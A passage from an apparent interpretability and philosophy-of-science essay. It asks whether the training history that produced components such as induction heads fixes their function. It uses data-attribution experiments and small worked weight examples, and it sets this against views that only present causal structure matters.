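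The passages that most influenced one induction head largely overlapped with those that influenced other induction heads, and much less with those that influenced other kinds of head. The data can therefore explain why a model has induction heads rather than none, but may not explain why one head rather than its neighbour became an induction head. The useful patterns also carried over between models. Synthetic text based on passages that influenced the smallest model raised induction scores in all four models by 10% to 16%. In the largest model, it raised the score from 0.508 to 0.558, while text based on that model's own influential passages raised it only to 0.521.

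The influence score counts only changes to the induction head's own parameters, so it misses any effect a passage may have by strengthening an earlier head that supplies the induction head's input. The retraining experiments include both routes, so they show that the passages matter but not through which route.

Changing the data also changed how much the models' predictions improved over the course of a long text. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that induction heads produce the improvement, though they acknowledge that there may be hidden confounders. Repetitive text could also affect other components that help with long contexts. Yin and Steinhardt found that ablation affects a very similar measure differently than it affects accuracy at learning tasks from examples, so the result may not extend to that ability.

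### From an effect to a function

If training gave a component its weights because of some effect, that effect might be called the component's function. Fresco and colleagues say a theory of function should distinguish functions from accidental benefits, allow that a part can fail at its function, and help explain why the part exists. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps explain why animals have hearts.

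Trained components have by-products too. Suppose a component with weight w adds w to one output, whose target is 1, and unavoidably adds 0.5w to another, whose target is 0. Then

L = ½(w − 1)² + ½(0.5w)²

change in w = η × [(1 − w) − 0.25w]

Training raises w to 0.8, so the second output is 0.4 when it should be 0. The weight grew because of its effect on the first output, and its effect on the second limited that growth. Training produced both effects, but only the effect on the first output explains why the weight isn't 0. The connection from "IN" to "utions" described earlier may be a by-product, like the effect on the second output here.

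We can tell the wanted effect from the unwanted one by removing each from the finished network, without a record of training. The network's loss is 0.10. Removing the unwanted effect lowers it to 0.02, and removing the wanted one raises it to 0.58. This comparison requires a standard for better and worse, which here comes from the loss.

A component's function is harder to identify when its role changes during training. If its function is the effect for which training first shaped it, the OLMoE head that now finds duplicate tokens still has the function of an induction head. Considering only recent training seems better, but there may be no recent change to cite, because in the one-weight example the updates stop once out equals t. We can then say only that training would restore the weight if something disturbed it, and even this is no longer true after training ends.

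Training can also give a component a use without changing it. Suppose w stays fixed at a random starting value of 0.5 and training changes only g. With x = 1 and r = 0, g goes to 2 and the output is 1. The later part uses the component because of its effect on the output, but that effect doesn't explain why the component has its rule. Dretske's rat is closer to this case, since its brain state indicated the light before training and learning changed what the state caused. Someone who says that training gave a component its function should therefore specify whether training shaped the component's rule, how later parts use it, or both.

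### Whether present causal structure is enough

Some philosophers, such as Dewhurst, think that history is irrelevant to what a component computes. Fresco and colleagues name Tucker as another. Tucker accepts that standards from outside a system may give it a function, but not that they determine what it computes. Causal abstraction doesn't depend on history either. Geiger and colleagues chose the weights of their small XNOR network by hand instead of training it.

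These critics are right about present behaviour, as the plankton example showed. Once we know x, w, g and r, learning how w got its value adds nothing to the explanation of that behaviour. *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports a similar and widespread criticism that Dretske explained why a type of state causes one type of movement rather than another, but not how the state's meaning contributes to each individual movement.

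The present weights don't always show why a component has its rule. In a finished network with w = −1 and g = −1, w may have adapted to a fixed g, g may have adapted to a fixed w, or the two may have developed together. An engineer could also have set both weights by hand. The network behaves identically in all four cases, including under every intervention on its finished parts. The claim that w became negative because g already was is true only in the first case. Saved checkpoints could show which weight changed, and retraining with g fixed at 1 would show whether w then became positive.
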